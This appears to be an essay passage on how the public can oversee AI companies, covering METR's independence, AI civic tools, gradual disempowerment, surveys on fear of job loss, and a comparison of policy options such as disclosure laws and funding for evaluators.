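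Most people know little about how AI works. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether language models rely on prediction, fixed rules or a copy of human intelligence. In the comparison group, 24 percent correctly chose prediction, fewer than would be expected from random guessing. People could learn this fact in a minute, but knowing it would not equip them to check METR's statistics.

Many decisions involve both specialist and public judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Specialists have to work out whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Anyone can then ask what the company had promised to do in that case and whether it did it.

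This division of labour depends on specialists who answer to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it shares a building with staff from AI companies.

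METR's published criticisms are evidence against the strongest form of this charge. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, an evaluator, unlike a tax inspector, needs the company's permission for access, and the ability to end that access gives the company power over the evaluator even if it never uses it.

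### Tools that read for people

AI could reduce the time that oversight takes. In *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a searchable database of elected officials' public statements, votes and campaign contributions, run by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California. In 2025, CalMatters added an AI tool that looks for anomalies, such as a legislator who changed position on an issue after a large donation. Reporters then investigate. Without the tool, someone would have to watch months of hearings to find the same lead.

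Such a tool could matter more than a shorter working week to the public-spirited voter in the section on theories. She valued an informed vote at about $20 but needed twenty hours to find out which candidate was better, and a four-day week did not make that worthwhile. If an AI tool did the searching and left her an hour of reading, the cost would be only $15, even if her working hours stayed the same.

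The tool also has to be accurate. If it led her to the worse candidate one time in five, the expected value of her vote would fall to $12 (four-fifths of $20 minus one-fifth of $20), less than the $15 her hour is worth. To justify the hour, the tool must mislead her less than one time in eight. In Germany, more than 150,000 people used Wahl.chat, an AI guide to the parties' positions, in its first four months. But researchers who tested such tools before the 2025 election raised serious concerns about bias and invented information.

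Everyone else can use the same technology. Brazil's courts adopted AI to clear their backlog. Schneier and Sanders report that lawyers then used it to file more lawsuits, and new cases rose by nearly 40 percent over five years. The two see some benefit in this, since suing the government is one way to hold it to account. But an agency that now receives 10,000 comments might soon receive 10 million, and would probably use AI to read them. A resident's carefully researched letter could then attract less attention.

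Software could also take part on people's behalf. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* considers models that would represent individual citizens, and cites a study in which more than 60 percent of people would accept a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. Delegating to such models would save people nearly all the time that participation takes, but they would no longer inform themselves and make their own judgments. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, warns that participation through automated tools may become more efficient while weakening the community ties that collective action depends on. If people join in because someone asks them, those who use a tool instead of going to a meeting may be less likely to be asked again.

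CalMatters can search legislators' records because legislators speak and vote in public, but no tool can summarise a framework the government withholds or a page a company has redacted.

### Free time without bargaining power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that automation could leave ordinary people with less power even if AI never disobeys anyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more of what people do at lower cost, institutions need people less. Those that keep relying on people may lose out to competitors that don't, so the change can happen without anyone intending it. Losing power in one area also makes losses elsewhere harder to resist, since companies that need fewer workers can spend more on influencing the government.

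Hollywood's writers used such bargaining power in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike freed much of their time, but they won because the studios had no new scripts. If studios could get acceptable scripts from AI, the same strike might win nothing, even though it would free just as much time.

Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government depends on large numbers of people earning money. If much of that income went to a few AI companies instead, the government would have a reason to keep those companies happy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and so have less need to bargain with their citizens.

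The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depend more on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. If wealth from AI works like wealth from oil, much depends on which rights and institutions people have before it arrives.

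Retired people are a good counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. They do little paid work and receive large public payments, yet politicians court them because they vote. The vote can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's work, and the vote might protect people less if hardly anyone's labour were needed. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), which draws on interviews with 40 researchers, funders and advocates, reports a widespread opinion among specialists, rather than a measured effect, that people need economic power before they can have political power.

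How people gain free time therefore affects their bargaining power as well as their income. Workers on a four-day week can still strike, because their employers need them on those four days. Workers whose jobs disappear gain five free days but can no longer strike. If they receive a basic income, they also depend on the government that pays it, although the Finnish experiment suggests that unconditional payments can make people more willing to vote.

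### Expecting to be replaced

Automation may put people off politics before it takes their jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. Such engagement includes discussing technology and helping to shape technology policy (University of Vienna, *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*).

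According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the average answer was only slightly pessimistic, at 3.16 on a five-point scale. People who already felt ignored by politics might also have been more likely to be pessimistic about AI.

To test cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI mainly replaced workers, and others read about one in which it mainly created jobs. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments.

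This is good evidence that the two messages have different effects, but it does not show whether the pessimistic one discouraged people or the optimistic one encouraged them. The experiments also measured what people said they were willing to do just after reading a short text. Such answers should be treated with caution, because in the petition study only about one in fourteen of those who intended to sign did so.

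Battiston and colleagues, who included a group that read no message, found partly the opposite. A statement that AI would harm workers raised by 6.7 percentage points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also found that the 37.5 percent of respondents who expect AI to replace workers tend to favour taxing and regulating it.

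These findings are compatible if pessimists want the government to act but doubt that their own efforts would persuade it. Supporting a tax on AI in a survey takes far less effort than campaigning for one. Similarly, unemployment seems to lower turnout less when politicians give people someone to blame. A warning about job losses may therefore mobilise people if it comes with a demand they can make and a decision they can affect. None of the three studies tested that combination.

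### Which policy strengthens which step

Governments could respond in several ways, and each helps with a different part of the path from free time to effective oversight.

| Policy | What it provides | Likely effect on oversight of AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter week at the same pay | Free time | Small, and mostly from people already involved | Very little freed time goes to politics |
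| Paid civic leave | Time for civic activity only | More workers at daytime hearings | Someone has to decide what counts |
| Paid citizens' assemblies | Time, information and discussion | Considered public judgement on risks and values | Officials can ignore the advice |
| Disclosure duties | Information | Journalists, evaluators and residents have something to check | Companies can redact |
| Funding for watchdogs | Expertise and sustained attention | Specialists test companies' technical claims | They need access that companies can't withdraw |

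A shorter week has many other benefits, but it is an inefficient way to increase civic activity. Over 48 weeks, a four-day week would free 384 hours per worker. At the American rate, 1.94 percent of that time, or about seven hours, would go to religion and volunteering. Two days of paid civic leave would free only 16 hours per worker, but if people used them as intended, the leave would produce about twice as much civic time as the four-day week.

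That comparison overstates the likely effect of civic leave, because many workers might not take it, or might use it for things they would have done anyway. Britain's Conservative Party promised in 2015 to give employees of large organisations three paid days a year for volunteering, but never made it law. Even a successful scheme might mostly help charities and sports clubs. To improve oversight of AI, the leave would have to cover attending hearings and reading official documents, and employers would have to accept that some staff would use it to oppose a data centre.

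Paid assemblies are better suited to questions of value, such as what level of risk a company should have to rule out. Sixty people who meet for eight hours a day over three weekends provide 2,880 hours of attention, more than twice the hours METR spent at Anthropic. Their advice would have more influence if a minister had to answer it publicly by a fixed date.

Disclosure duties work even if nobody gains free time, because one reporter or evaluator can read a document for everyone. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, much as Pateman hoped a basic income would. Companies may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A stronger rule would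 give an independent auditor or a legislative committee the right to see what the public cannot, essentially what Byrne has asked Anthropic for.

Funding watchdogs would cost little compared with any of the policies that free time. If a government paid for 100 specialist evaluators at $400,000 each, including equipment and support, the total would be $40 million a year, or about 15 cents per American adult. Shevin and colleagues' interviewees saw independent measurement as essential to holding AI companies to account, and some doubted that state legislators have the capacity to enforce the laws they pass. A government that funds the evaluators might also pressure them, but a fixed budget and a legal right of access would reduce that risk.

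None of these policies punishes a company that behaves badly. Evidence from an assembly or an evaluator still has to reach a regulator, a court or an electorate that can act on it, and the experiments on public monitoring suggest that information often achieves little without a penalty.

Shortening the working week would also take much longer than strengthening oversight directly. A legislature could pass a disclosure law or fund a team of evaluators within a year. France took about four years to phase in its 35-hour week, and civic habits may take years more to form. If another country began in 2027 and moved at the same pace, much of any civic benefit would come after 2030. Governments are writing the rules for AI now, and the time that AI saves at work has so far seldom become free time.

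For the next few years, public oversight of AI will have to rely mostly on time people already have. Many Americans with ample free time told Gallup they had wanted to volunteer but nobody had invited them. Groups suing for government documents or preparing for data-centre hearings could invite them now.
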